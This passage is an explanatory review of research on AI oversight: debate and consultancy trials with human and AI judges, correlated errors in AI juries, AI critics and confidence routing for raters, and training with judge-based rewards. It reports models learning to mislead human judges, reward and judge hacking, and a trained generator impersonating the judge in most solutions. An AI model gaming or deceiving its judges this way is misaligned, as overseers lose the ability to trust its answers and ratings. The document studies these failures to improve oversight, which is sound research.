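The trial is also weak evidence about wrong beliefs. Sceptics began only two to four points behind the mainstream group, so their general views hardly affected their answers on specific claims. The judges who began at least 70% sure of a wrong answer are a better test. Debate corrected 33% of those answers and consultancy corrected 42%, but the difference isn't significant.

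### Unfamiliar technology

In a paper accepted in 2026 by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, Carro and colleagues deliberately linked the general belief to the specific question, as in the example of supersonic aircraft. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and 3D-printed organs, and wrote ten pairs of specific statements about each.

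People's general beliefs were a reasonably good predictor of the specific statements they chose. Before reading a debate, people with the right general belief chose the right specific statement 62% of the time, compared with 20% for people with the wrong one.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the debates, with three turns each of at most 100 words. Each participant judged only one session, so nobody could learn from earlier ones, and the instructions barred them from looking anything up. The team recruited about 690 people and kept 507. It excluded those who rushed or failed an attention check, and randomly dropped some responses when too many people held the same belief.

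| Protocol | People | Right before | Right after | Switched to the right answer | Switched to the wrong answer | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 people | 4 people | 58 → 68 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 people | 18 people | 57 → 73 |

The improvement with debate remains significant after correction for the number of tests (p = .028). Consultancy changed more answers than debate and raised people's confidence more, but about as many answers changed for the worse as for the better.

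### How much debate corrected

Of the 54 people who began with a wrong answer, 19 changed it after the debate, or about one in three. The rate was nearly the same for people with the wrong general belief (13 of 36) and people with the right one (6 of 18). Accuracy rose by 24 points among people with the wrong belief and 9 points among those with the right one, mainly because the people with the wrong belief had more wrong answers to correct. Even so, people with the wrong belief were right only 44% of the time after the debate, and they did worse than the 50% expected from guessing under every protocol in the study.

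The size of the gain therefore depends on how many people start out wrong. The debates corrected 35% of wrong answers and spoiled 11% of right ones. At those rates, if 80 out of 100 people began with the right answer, debate would correct about seven answers and spoil eight or nine, so accuracy would fall slightly. On these figures, debate helps only when fewer than about 77% of judges begin with the right answer, though this threshold is rough because only four people switched the wrong way. The team chose topics on which about half the judges would begin with a false belief, so the same protocol might show no benefit on questions that most people get right.

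The evidence that debate works better than consultancy is weaker than the two trends suggest. Final accuracy differed by nine points, which chance could easily produce with groups of 80 and 92. The main evidence for debate is the change within each group, but the debate group happened to start ten points lower and so had more room to improve.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate corrects the general belief or only the answer to one question. They had 89 people read a debate on one subtopic and then answer a question about another. After a debate about US policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s, the question might be whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. People were right 58.4% of the time, close to the 57.6% for people who answered the question under debate, so the team concluded that the benefit appears to transfer.

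The data don't establish this. The result isn't significantly better than guessing (p = 1.0 after correction), and the true difference between the two groups could plausibly be 13 points or more in either direction. These participants also hadn't answered the second question before the debate, so it's unclear whether they improved on it. A larger trial that asks both questions before and after the debate would settle this fairly cheaply.

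### AI judges with and without an assigned belief

Carro and colleagues showed the same debates to AI judges. Five commercial models answered between 85% and 93% of the questions correctly before seeing the debates, so the team gave them a standing instruction to hold a wrong belief, in imitation of people who have one.

| Judge | No assigned belief | Right general belief | Wrong general belief |
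|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| People, with their own beliefs | – | 61.7% → 70.2% | 20.0% → 44.4% |

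Without an assigned belief, GPT-5.2 became significantly more accurate with debate (p = .044). Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate, though this change narrowly missed significance (p = .068). Two teams, each using a different one of these models, might have reached opposite conclusions. Claude Sonnet 4 did no better with debate than with consultancy.

Three small open models became less accurate, but only the drop for Google's Gemma-3-4B, from 72% to 48%, was significant. Much of the decline was due to the order of the arguments. Gemma was right in 68% of debates when the correct side came first and in 27% when it came second.

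Models with an assigned wrong belief were harder to correct than people with a real one. None of the five models got above 27%, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 moved further from the truth. The models may have been following instructions, because the prompt asked them to answer from the assigned perspective, though it also asked them to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. People who are sincerely mistaken have no such instructions, so these runs are a poor guide to how debate affects them.

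To imitate human judges more fully, Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o each judge's age, education, politics and COVID-19 opinions. After debates, these AI judges were right 78.5% of the time if the debaters knew the profile and 77.3% if they didn't. The human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and GPT-4o without a profile 69.8%. The team took these results as a sign that AI judges with human-like profiles could help supervise frontier models.

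More accurate AI judges may still be bad substitutes for the people they imitate. When the team gave GPT-4o the debates that people had judged, its verdict matched the human judge's 68% of the time without a profile and 66% with one. Two judges who are right 77% and 70% of the time would agree on about 61% of true-or-false questions even if their errors were independent. The profiles apparently did little to help GPT-4o reproduce a particular person's mistakes.

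### Votes and discussion

Other judges may be able to make up for one judge's blind spots. Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata argued in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that diverse juries could limit judge hacking, and Carro and colleagues set out to test this. Such blind spots are part of a wider concern about the quality of human supervision. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list biased and context-sensitive judgement as one of five bottlenecks. The others include limited attention and expertise.

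Suppose three jurors, instead of one judge, hear the 1,000-step argument, and each misjudges ten steps. If they all misjudge the same ten, a dishonest debater can win just as easily as against a single judge. If their errors are unrelated, the majority will judge every step correctly in about three arguments out of four.

Carro and colleagues formed 72 human juries after the fact by grouping people who had read the same debate and answered alone. With equal votes, jury accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by each person's stated confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest final accuracy of any protocol they tried with people. Both gains are significant (p = .028).

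The advantage of weighting amounts to two juries out of 72. Voting also added less than the 19-point gains suggest, because the same 216 people improved by 13 points individually. A majority vote exaggerates whichever way a group leans. If three independent jurors are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time, and if each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65%. A 20-point rise for individuals thus becomes a 30-point rise for the jury.

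The jurors' prior beliefs affected accuracy more than the voting rule did. With weighted votes, juries were right after the debate 86% of the time when most jurors had started with the right general belief, and 44% of the time when most had started with the wrong one.

These people's verdicts were more often correct when they were more confident. After a debate, 61% of all their verdicts were correct, compared with 75% of those held with a confidence of at least 85. For AI judges with an assigned belief, confidence mostly reflected that belief. AI judges told to hold the wrong belief were less confident when they answered correctly, so weighting their votes by confidence would give more weight to their wrong answers.

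Discussion didn't help people either. In one condition, after reading the debate, groups of two to four people talked for three to ten minutes in a chat room with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another condition, each person talked with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy rose by three percentage points, which isn't significant.

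Discussion could make AI juries less accurate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some assigned right beliefs and others wrong ones, had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Judges in the minority switched sides far more often than judges in the majority.

Even when they didn't have to agree, minority judges with the right belief abandoned a correct answer 26% of the time, whereas minority judges with the wrong belief adopted the correct answer only 18% of the time. Carro and colleagues suggest that "incorrect positions could be more persuasive than correct ones". That would count against the 2018 claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the difference between the two groups isn't statistically significant in panels of three. The team also offers a simpler explanation, that models told to hold a false belief may stick to it more firmly. It ran this comparison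 only with AI panels, not with people.

The pattern reversed when the jurors were different models with different demographic profiles. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58% to 64%, but slightly lowered the accuracy of panels made up of copies of the same model. This is the study's best evidence for diverse juries, although it doesn't show whether the mix of models or the profiles made the difference.

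### Jurors who make the same mistakes

Mixing models may not make their errors independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine AI judges from seven model families on language questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli then estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ (the Greek letter phi) is the average correlation between their errors. If φ is 0, every vote counts in full. If φ is 1, the whole panel is worth one vote. On the main dataset φ was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above about 2.6.

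All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such question on average. The panel was not meaningfully more accurate than its best member, and on two of three datasets it was several points less accurate. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even when they used the correct answers.

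Human annotators did better on the same measure, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. This comparison somewhat favours people, because Kohli took the majority verdict of 100 annotators as the right answer. When the models all disagreed with the crowd, that counted as a shared error even if the crowd was wrong.

Copies of one model are even less independent. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, sampled several verdicts from the same model and found error correlations between 0.66 and 0.97. With one small model, increasing the number of votes from one to five raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Juries of models from different families also did worse than independent voters would have. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that the best of ten three-member juries of small models beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points.

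An AI jury may offer little protection against judge hacking, because a trick that works on one member will often work on the rest. People seem to make more varied mistakes, except on questions where a misconception is common. A developer could reduce the risk that jurors share a misconception by asking candidates about their beliefs first and choosing people who disagree with each other, which doesn't require knowing who is right. For the honesty project, half the raters might be people who expect this kind of training to work and half people who doubt it.

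None of these experiments tested a jury against a debater trained to exploit it. In the trial by Carro and colleagues, the researchers chose the statements that the debaters had to defend, so no debater could search for claims that most of a jury would misjudge.

### Replacing people with AI judges

Three trials have put people and AI models in the judge's seat under similar rules, with different results.

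| Trial | Subject of the debates | Human accuracy after debate | AI accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | A story the judge couldn't read | 88% | 76% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Claims about COVID-19 | 70% | 70–79% |
| Carro and colleagues | Unfamiliar technology | 58% | 79–96% (five commercial models with no assigned belief) |

Newer models are better judges, which may explain part of the reversal, but prior knowledge probably explains a good deal of it. Facts about supersonic aircraft are likely to be in a model's training data, whereas the judges in the first trial had to work out what was in the story from the debate. On a hard-to-verify task, the judge can't have learned the answer in advance either. An AI judge that scores 90% on known facts may do so because it remembers them, and may be no better than a person at weighing arguments about something new.

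Researchers who use AI judges to predict how people would respond need models that make the same mistakes as people. Giving models assigned beliefs or personal profiles hasn't achieved this so far. Human and AI judges also differed on protocol design questions, such as whether debate beats consultancy and whether confident votes should count for more. AI judges are still an inexpensive way to find flaws such as sensitivity to the order of arguments, but researchers need human judges to learn whether a protocol corrects people's beliefs.

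AI judges that supply the verdicts in training need to be right and hard to exploit, but they don't need to resemble people. Current models may well be right more often than non-experts on many questions. But a developer would typically use one model to judge every debate, so a debater that learned to exploit one of the model's errors could win with the same trick every time. A changing group of human judges wouldn't all share the same blind spots.

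## AI help for human raters at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Companies that train models on human ratings have a practical reason to help their raters, since training may reward any mistake a rater misses. OpenAI gave raters AI critics that pointed out possible flaws. Google DeepMind tried several kinds of help and also had an AI rater handle the cases it was confident about, leaving the rest to people. OpenAI's code reviews and Google DeepMind's fact checks both used answers from working chatbots, so they were closer to practice than debates about stories.

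### OpenAI's critics

For *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained a language model to criticise summaries. A typical critique was that a summary had placed a story in a medieval kingdom without mentioning that the kingdom was in a video game. Raters then listed every flaw they could find in summaries of longer texts, reading only as much of each text as they needed. Some also saw up to eight critiques from the model.

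The team asked people to write misleading summaries and record what was wrong with them, so that the flaws would be known in advance. Raters who saw the critiques found the recorded flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those who didn't. Across all the summaries, raters with critiques listed about 50% more flaws. The writers of the misleading summaries accepted 71% of the criticisms from assisted raters and 73% of those from unassisted ones. The error rate barely changed, but because assisted raters wrote more criticisms, they made about 0.4 mistaken ones per summary instead of 0.2.

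Even with help, raters missed more than half of the recorded flaws. The team's measurements also suggested that models could sometimes recognise a bad answer without describing the flaw, and this gap didn't clearly narrow in larger models.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to code with CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4. In one example, a program was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir". It checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir", so it would also have accepted files in a folder called "/safedir2". CriticGPT pointed this out and suggested a safer check.

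Most of CriticGPT's training data came from the planted bugs that Leike described. Contractors also had to check that an existing critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts, which made the bugs noticeably subtler. Other contractors, from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers, then reviewed code containing such bugs. They had a median of five years' experience in Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece, but CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs. The team thought this was mainly because the contractors made fewer comments, and partly because they didn't know some of the software libraries involved.

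In another condition, contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. Their reviews were more thorough than those of people working alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's. They deleted comments more often than they added them, so the joint reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, though still more than reviews people wrote without it. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reported that a second reviewer preferred the assisted reviews to unassisted ones more than 60% of the time. It also acknowledged that raters sometimes made mistakes after reading about invented bugs. OpenAI was then starting to build similar critics into its rating process.

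A critic that lists more problems will catch more real ones but also report more that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues could adjust the length of the list, but they didn't know which balance between real and false problems would produce the best ratings.

They also tried the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which didn't involve code. When the critic reported a problem, another rater reviewed the answer with the critique and marked it down substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers to a similar degree. The comparison probably overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem.

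Neither OpenAI study trained a model on the assisted ratings, so neither shows that catching more errors leads to a better model. McAleese and colleagues noted that it might not, because a critic can correct some human biases but introduce new ones. If the critic makes the same mistakes with every rater, the ratings will contain a systematic error.

### Checking facts at Google DeepMind

Raters in *Human-AI complementarity* judged whether single sentences from Gemini's answers to real users were accurate. Gemini wrote the answers in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical claim might be that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. Raters could search the web. Trained fact-checkers had already supplied the right answers for 1,918 sentences, with three checkers assigned to each.

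The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had trained on human demonstrations of fact-checking. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied about each claim and judged whether the sentence was accurate. The team ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded runs in the wrong format and took the most common verdict. The rater's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict.

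The AI rater was right about 87.7% of the sentences. Individually, the 475 people in the first round were right 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority verdict on each sentence, from an average of 5.5 ratings, raised their accuracy to 80.6%, although an appendix to the study gives 84.7%. Both figures are below the AI rater's, but people could still improve the overall result if they were more accurate than the AI rater on some identifiable group of sentences.

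### How routing by confidence works

Routing means deciding, case by case, whether to use the AI rater's verdict or a person's. In this invented example, an AI rater and a group of people both judge 1,000 sentences, with the following results.

| AI rater's confidence | Sentences | AI rater right | People right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 800 | 760 (95%) | 640 (80%) |
| Low | 200 | 120 (60%) | 140 (70%) |
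| All | 1,000 | 880 (88%) | 780 (78%) |

If the developer uses the AI rater's verdicts on the high-confidence sentences and human verdicts on the others, 760 + 140 = 900 verdicts are right, or 90%. This is better than the AI rater or the people alone. The gain over the AI rater alone follows the same formula as in the trials with chat assistants, f × (h − m). People replace the AI rater on 20% of the sentences and are 10 points more accurate on them, so overall accuracy rises by 2 points.

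In the actual study, the human majority vote decided the 280 sentences on which the AI rater's confidence was 0.62 or lower. The majority was correct on 71.3% of these, compared with 60.5% for the AI rater. The combination was 89.3% accurate overall, a significant improvement on the AI rater alone (p = .012). The team chose the threshold that worked best on the study's own sentences, so the gain would probably be somewhat smaller on new ones.

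Routing only corrects mistakes that the AI rater is unsure about. Based on the published percentages, the rater misjudged about 236 sentences, and about 110 of those were among the 280 that went to people. It was highly confident about the other 125 or so, more than half of its mistakes, so no one checked them. In the honesty project, an AI rater that was confident in the agent's report would never pass it to a person, even if the agent had discarded failed runs.

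### Which kinds of help caused overreliance

The team then tested whether the AI rater could help people with the sentences it had been unsure about. People were already better than the AI rater on these sentences, so its help could easily have made them less accurate. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, worked with different parts of its output or none. The table shows individual accuracy on the 280 sentences for three of the groups.

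| What people saw | All 280 sentences | When the AI rater was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with its reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row. Showing people the AI rater's reasoning and verdicts helped them most when the rater was right, but led many of them to repeat its mistakes when it was wrong. Showing only the overall verdict and a confidence score also caused significant overreliance. With the verdict alone, the drop was small enough to be due to chance.

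Quotations and search results helped when the AI rater was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Search results alone made little difference. People apparently benefited from having the relevant passage found for them, but did better when they drew the conclusion themselves. This fits the debates about stories, in which quotations helped judges more than arguments did. The statistical evidence is modest, because quotations were the best of nine kinds of help and the improvement (p = .023) wouldn't be significant after a standard correction for nine comparisons.

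Another group read two AI-written cases, one for each verdict, much like a single-turn debate. They didn't overrely on the AI rater, but they were right only 64.9% of the time, no better than without help. They may have ignored the arguments, which were twice as long as any other form of help. The team also hadn't trained the model to argue for both sides, so this was a weak test of debate.

Raters relied too much on the AI even though they read in several places that its output might be misleading and their instructions told them to be critical of it. In a further trial, people could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay by getting at least 80% right. When the AI rater was wrong, those who saw its reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse than people who had the same bonus but no help.

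### What changed when raters had practised

The team repeated the condition with quotations using a larger group, to get several assisted ratings for each sentence. The majority verdict was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. This raised the whole system's accuracy to 91.3%, the study's best result and two percentage points above routing with unassisted people.

But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the larger group could include people who had taken part before, whereas the unassisted ratings came from the first round, when the task was new to the participants. In a later round, the team collected assisted and unassisted ratings at the same time, both from people who could have had practice. Routing then reached 90.5% with quotations and 90.3% without them, so practice may account for most of the two-point difference.

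By then, unassisted raters individually judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1%, though some of the change could be due to better raters being more likely to return. Quotations no longer helped raters significantly. The full output, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered their accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

A laboratory therefore can't test a form of help once and assume it will keep working. Its raters will gain experience and its AI rater will change, and either could make help that was once useful cause errors. Routing itself was more robust in this study, and still beat the AI rater by more than two points after people had practised.

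### Attempts on a wider range of tasks

Rishub Jain co-led the Google DeepMind study and has since moved to Sampura Research, a nonprofit working on human-AI complementarity. He also led two follow-ups. For *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from more than 420 people on 1,886 questions. The questions covered expert knowledge, logic, facts, long texts and the detection of deception. The AI rater was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

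The team left out one set of factual questions because GPT-5-mini got 98.3% of them right. On the 952 remaining test questions, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and the human majority 49.9%. The best routing rule reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points, or about four questions, over GPT-5-mini alone. The team estimated that the study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect that small, so the result is compatible with no gain.

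People were right where GPT-5-mini was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect routing would have gained no more than that. GPT-5-mini's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions those were, which limited the gain further. On the three tests of deception, its confidence predicted its mistakes no better than chance. Yet people could have helped on these tests. In one, they noticed warning signs familiar from everyday fraud, while GPT-5-mini was better at spotting sabotage hidden among routine operations.

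Xu and colleagues also tried two kinds of help on the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident. In the first, people saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above GPT-5-mini's 37.7%. Most of the improvement came from accepting good suggestions. People gained 17.4 points on questions that GPT-5-mini had answered correctly and 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance.

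In the second, GPT-5-mini split each question into smaller ones and passed those with low confidence to people. This raised accuracy by 25 points on the QuALITY stories and 10 points on factual questions, but lowered it by 42 points on graduate-level science questions. Each figure comes from a few dozen questions at most. The method made no difference on the deception tests because the smaller questions left out the deception. Given a conversation about gardening in which an AI system might be acting deceptively, GPT-5-mini produced questions about the gardening advice, and nobody was asked whether the AI system was behaving suspiciously. Iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling also depend on splitting tasks up, so they could fail in the same way.

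For the second follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) deliberately chose tasks on which people and models both made many mistakes. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including whether a plan for a robot was safe and whether an AI system was lying. The human majority was right 62.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 65.3%.

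| Study | AI rater alone | Human majority | Perfect routing | Routing in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Human-AI complementarity* | 87.7% | 80.6% | – | 89.3% |
| Xu and colleagues | 68.9% | 49.9% | about 78% | 69.3% |
| Shi and colleagues | 65.3% | 62.5% | 78.0% | on average 0.3 points below the better of the two |

Perfect routing would have added almost 13 points in the last study, because people were often right when Claude Sonnet was wrong. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and rater. Even when they chose the best routing rule for each combination in hindsight, the average result was slightly worse than using only the people or only the model, whichever was more accurate. Predicting mistakes from the internal activity of a small open model gave no consistent gain either.

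People corrected fewer mistakes when they had AI help. On questions that Claude Sonnet got wrong, people were right 36.7% of the time without help, but only 20.6% of the time when they saw its three most likely answers. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, because they did better on the questions it got right. On detailed plans that were unsafe, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2%. This loss matters more to an overseer than a few extra correct verdicts on safe plans.

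The team had shuffled the three answers and hidden the model's confidence to discourage people from deferring to it. Shi and colleagues caution that they ran the conditions as separate studies without confirmed random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, a second kind of help, based on splitting up the task with Gemini, produced much the same pattern. The Google DeepMind study had also found much the same pattern when people saw the AI rater's reasoning and verdicts.

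### Is human judgement too inconsistent?

All of these methods assume that human judgement is worth preserving. The commenter who told Bridgers and colleagues that an AI system could forecast a committee's decision also doubted that human judgement could anchor oversight. The commenter argued that people aren't very consistent even in neutral conditions, and that their conclusions can depend on how someone frames an argument or on what they happen to have read. It may therefore make little sense to talk about making their judgements more accurate. Encouraging people to reflect might not solve the problem either, if snap judgements are an important part of being human. The commenter wanted AI systems to learn a notion of human values that accounts for inconsistency and disagreement.

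Bridgers and colleagues replied that people can be bad at stating or applying their values and still be the only source of information about what those values are. If nobody would endorse an AI system's action even under the best conditions for judging it, the action doesn't fit human values. They proposed improving the conditions in which people make these judgements. For example, carefully selected people could discuss a series of questions, and an AI system could turn their answers into draft rules and show how the rules would apply in particular situations. The participants could then criticise the draft, and the system could point out where their criticisms contradicted their earlier answers.

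The commenter agreed that people are the source of information about human values, so the dispute was about how to use them. The objection is weak for fact-checking, since a sentence about algae is either accurate or not, and a majority vote removes some of the inconsistency between raters. It is more serious for values, because someone has to decide which conditions are best for judging, and a different choice might lead the same people to a different conclusion. But forecasting a committee's decision has the same problem, as the forecast depends on what the imagined committee has read and who presents the case to it.

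### Whether complementarity will last

People can improve on an AI rater's accuracy only if they are right about some of the cases it gets wrong and someone can tell which cases those are. The first condition will become harder to meet on any fixed task as AI raters improve. Shi and colleagues rejected several candidate tests because a model already made too few mistakes on them. One of these tests was detecting backdoors hidden in code, where the model was right 95.8% of the time.

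If a better AI rater in the invented example got 75% of the low-confidence sentences right instead of 60%, sending those sentences to the same people would lower overall accuracy by one point instead of raising it by two. The developer would have to send people fewer sentences, and eventually there might be none worth sending.

The second condition is already hard to meet. Better predictions of an AI rater's mistakes could produce gains with today's raters, and Shi and colleagues found many mistakes that people could have corrected. But so far, routing has produced a clear gain only with the oldest AI rater, on one kind of task. The three studies differ too much to establish a trend, but it would be unwise to count on people continuing to raise average accuracy on factual questions.

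The Google DeepMind team gives other reasons to keep people involved. AI ability is uneven, so a model that is better overall may still fail where people don't. Shi and colleagues found some support for this, since Claude Sonnet's and Gemini's errors overlapped more with each other than either model's did with people's. Human values also change, and people will have to say what they want in situations nobody has faced before. Finally, an AI rater might sabotage the ratings.

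This last reason holds even if people are no more accurate than the AI rater, as long as they judge independently of it. Help that shows them the AI rater's verdict makes them less independent. Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them any advice, and testing new kinds of help on answers that the AI rater confidently misjudges. Routing by confidence would never send those answers to people, so a laboratory would also need to give them a random sample of the cases where the AI rater seems sure.

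## Debate verdicts as training rewards, with an AI judge in place of people

The trials at OpenAI and Google DeepMind measured how well people judged a fixed set of answers. Once a developer trains a model on people's judgements, its answers shift towards whatever the judges approve.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small language models on rewards designed to imitate human approval, then asked people to judge answers from before and after the training. For questions about the QuALITY stories, 35 hired readers saw which of two answers the model chose and its argument, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with access to the story. For programming problems, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

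| Task and source of reward | Judges' error rate, before → after training | Wrong answers that judges accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model for general chat | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the models' accuracy barely changed. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and still made more mistakes. Those programs were harder to read, and some incorrect ones passed every test a student wrote.

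A later re-analysis weakens the story results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code had cut each story to about a tenth of its average length. They estimate that this left the model without enough text to answer at least 86% of the questions. The reward model received none of the story. When they trained a newer model and gave both it and the reward model the full text, its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign of reward hacking. They re-ran only one of the two story set-ups and didn't repeat the human trial. Wen and colleagues replied, in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, that real supervisors often have no time to check a long source, and that training software commonly cuts texts.

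The story figures therefore come from a model that usually had no way to determine the answer and was trained on rewards from another model that couldn't check it, so it could learn almost nothing except persuasion. The programming result looks more reliable. About 30% of the problem descriptions were cut short, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of that effect.

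### How a good judge becomes a bad reward

Suppose an AI judge accepts every wrong answer that cites a famous theorem and catches 90% of a model's other wrong answers. At first only 2% of the wrong answers cite such a theorem, so the judge catches about 88% overall and looks reliable. But in training, wrong answers that cite one always earn a reward, while the others earn it only 10% of the time, so the model learns to cite famous theorems. Once all its wrong answers cite one, the same judge catches none of them.

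This is judge hacking under training, and a single test of a protocol's accuracy can't rule it out. Wang (2026) observed it in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, using two very small models, school mathematics problems and fixed AI judges. With one weak judge, the share of the smaller model's answers that the judge accepted rose from 68% to 100%, while the share that were right fell from 33% to 9%. With a much better judge, acceptance rose from 47% to 58% and accuracy stayed at 33%. Even this judge accepted a solution in which the larger model correctly counted 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave their total as 31 instead of 41.

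### Google DeepMind's training experiment

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* was the first paper to report that training debaters made an AI judge more accurate. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether training with debate also improves a model's own answers.

In the protocol, a generator called Alice solves a mathematics problem and a critic called Bob argues that the solution is wrong. A judge reads both and decides whether Alice's final answer is right. One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays both Alice and Bob under different instructions and is trained in both roles. The judge is a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and is not trained. On its own, the judge solves about two-thirds of the problems. The model being trained starts slightly below that level and soon passes it.

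The judge gives eight verdicts on each debate. If r is the share that favours Alice, her reward is r and Bob's is 1 − r. For example, if six verdicts favour Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

The problems resemble those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, and have known answers. The team used these answers to measure accuracy but not to set the debate rewards. For comparison, the team also trained Alice with the same judge but no critic, and separately on the true answers as an approximate upper limit.

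| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge, with no critic | 72.6% |
| The judge, after a critique by Bob | 74.7% |
| The true answers | 77.3% |

With the run without a critic as the baseline and the run on true answers as the upper limit, the performance gap recovered is:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

The gain is about two percentage points in absolute terms. The share of the gap it closes is less certain than it looks, because the upper limit comes from a single training run. If that run's true peak were 75.9%, the lower end of the team's estimate, the gain would close 66% of the gap.

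### Why stability matters more than the peak

The team found these peaks by comparing the model's answers with the truth throughout training and picking the best moment. A developer can't do that when the task is hard to verify. In the baseline, the reward kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall, so a developer who watched only the reward would have trained past the peak. With debate, accuracy levelled off near its highest value, so stopping late would have reduced accuracy only slightly.

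The team traced the difference to the judge, whose reliability it measured with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). This is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers that the judge accepts, and FN is the number of right answers that it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers that it accepts, and TN is the number of wrong answers that it rejects.

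Suppose Alice gets 70 of 100 problems right. Early in training, the judge accepts 63 of the right answers and 9 of the wrong ones, which gives an MCC of 0.61. Later it accepts all 70 right answers and 27 of the 30 wrong ones, and the MCC falls to 0.27. Alice's average reward rises from 0.72 to 0.97, but she solves no more problems than before.

In the real baseline the MCC fell steadily, while with debate it held up for much longer. The transcripts show some of what went wrong. Without a critic, Alice learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge or Bob, and was doing so in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With debate, Alice didn't develop these habits, though she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

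### Why the critic had to be brief

In pilot runs without a length limit, Bob's critiques kept getting longer, and he won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long texts. The team reports in its blog post that accuracy then collapsed. If Bob wins whatever Alice writes, her reward no longer depends on whether her solutions are right.

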